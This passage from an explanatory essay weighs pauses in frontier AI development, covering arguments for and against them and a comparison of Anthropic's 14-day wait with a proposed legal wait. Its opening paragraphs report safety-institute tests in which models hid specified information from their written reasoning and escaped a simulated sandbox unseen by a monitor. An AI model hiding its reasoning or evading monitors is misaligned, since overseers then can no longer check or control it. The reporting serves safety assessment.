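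AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, up from six minutes for the best model tested before. Newer models were better at leaving specified information out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

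In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). This suggests that finding no problems in two weeks of monitoring is weaker evidence of safety than it would have been a year earlier. The experiment doesn't show that such escapes are likely in a well-protected company, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

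In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to launch a project, a month of testing was worthwhile only if it caught more than a fifth of the dangerous cases. If models hide their reasoning or recognise tests, a real test could catch too few dangerous cases to justify the time. Some of the pause might then be better spent improving the tests than running them.

### The case against pausing

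A pause could also lead to deaths by delaying medical treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved 5% of them, three million more people would die. The Institute for Progress adds that a pause could delay economic growth and scientific discoveries, though it notes that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall if companies use the freed chips to spread existing AI.

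wolajacy fears that a pause would become permanent and humanity would never develop superintelligence. On this view, that would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone alive today would eventually die of something that superintelligence might have cured. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well without a pause and a 90% chance with one, as long as development restarts. If a permanent stop is as bad as a catastrophe and q is its probability, a pause is worthwhile only when

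0.90 × (1 − q) > 0.80

which means q must be below about 11%. So even people who agree that a pause would halve the risk could disagree about whether to have one.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is very unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about a technology with such large benefits. The 1992 moratorium on nuclear tests gives some reason for doubt, since it was set for nine months and has lasted more than three decades. But few people stood to gain from more nuclear tests, whereas AI companies, their investors and their customers would press hard for an AI pause to end. Grace also thinks the possible harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

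Competition with rivals is another argument against pausing. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. A country that stopped for a year might find that a less careful government had caught up, and then have to race with less time for safety. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could resume if China was about to overtake it. The United States would need to know how far China had got, so the Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to monitor foreign AI development better.

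A pause also gives power to whoever enforces it. If an agency can lengthen the wait for one company's model, it can hand the lead to a competitor. A government could threaten to do so to get a company's cooperation on something else. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a rule based on safety cases is particularly open to this abuse. An international ban would give governments even more power, because they would need to know where powerful chips are and what people are doing with them. The Institute for Progress would accept only measures that don't create a regulator likely to be misused.

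Leicht draws the opposite conclusion about state power, arguing that a limit on speed prepared in advance could keep politicians who are suddenly frightened by AI from shutting down a laboratory or coming close to nationalising the industry. The Institute for Progress similarly worries that a backlash could lead to crude measures such as a ban on data centres, which would slow useful applications as well as risky research.

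These objections matter most for long or open-ended pauses. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't keep any product from customers, gives up little of the company's lead and gives the state no new power. An international halt would prevent rivals from gaining ground only if every important country took part and could check on the others, and it would lose the most benefits and give governments the most power.

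### A checklist for the two waits

The history of moratoria suggests asking who will make which decision when a pause ends, and what could change that decision. The table applies these and three other questions to Anthropic's 14-day wait and to the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

| | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision at the end | None announced | An agency may lengthen the wait, but need not decide on each model |
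| A test that could change it | Staff can test the model, but no stated result extends the wait | Mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models, under separate parts of the plan |
| Assigned staff and computing power | More than 100 people moving to safety work across the company, with no computing power reserved for the wait | None assigned to the wait itself |
| Exit rule | Ends automatically; Anthropic can change or drop it | Ends automatically unless the agency acts |
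| Coverage of work that would otherwise continue | Stops capability research with the new model, but not with older ones | The same limit for every frontier company |

Staffing is the only strength of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Parekh notes that safety and security teams can use the new model during that period, which gives them time to find problems. But if they find a problem on day 13, the rule doesn't require anyone to act on it. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait over time, and Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

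The company could fix much of this without lengthening the wait. Before a model finished training, it could name the person who would decide whether to use the model in capability research, list the findings that would rule out that use, and reserve chips for the tests. It could also keep the wait in place until that person signed a decision. METR's evaluators, who already work inside Anthropic, could check whether the decision followed from the evidence.

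The longer wait leaves time for the 20 business days of testing that the European code recommends, plus a month or more for repairs and a second round of tests. The main weakness of this wait is that an agency could let the time run out without looking at the results. A law could require the agency to publish a decision on each model before the wait ends. If the agency missed that deadline, the law could extend the wait by 30 days and then let it end even without a decision. This would prevent a missed deadline from releasing a model immediately or blocking it for years.

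Neither wait stops researchers from using the previous model to build the next one. Preventing this would mean halting all capability research during each wait, which would cost companies far more and make them much more eager to get around the rule.
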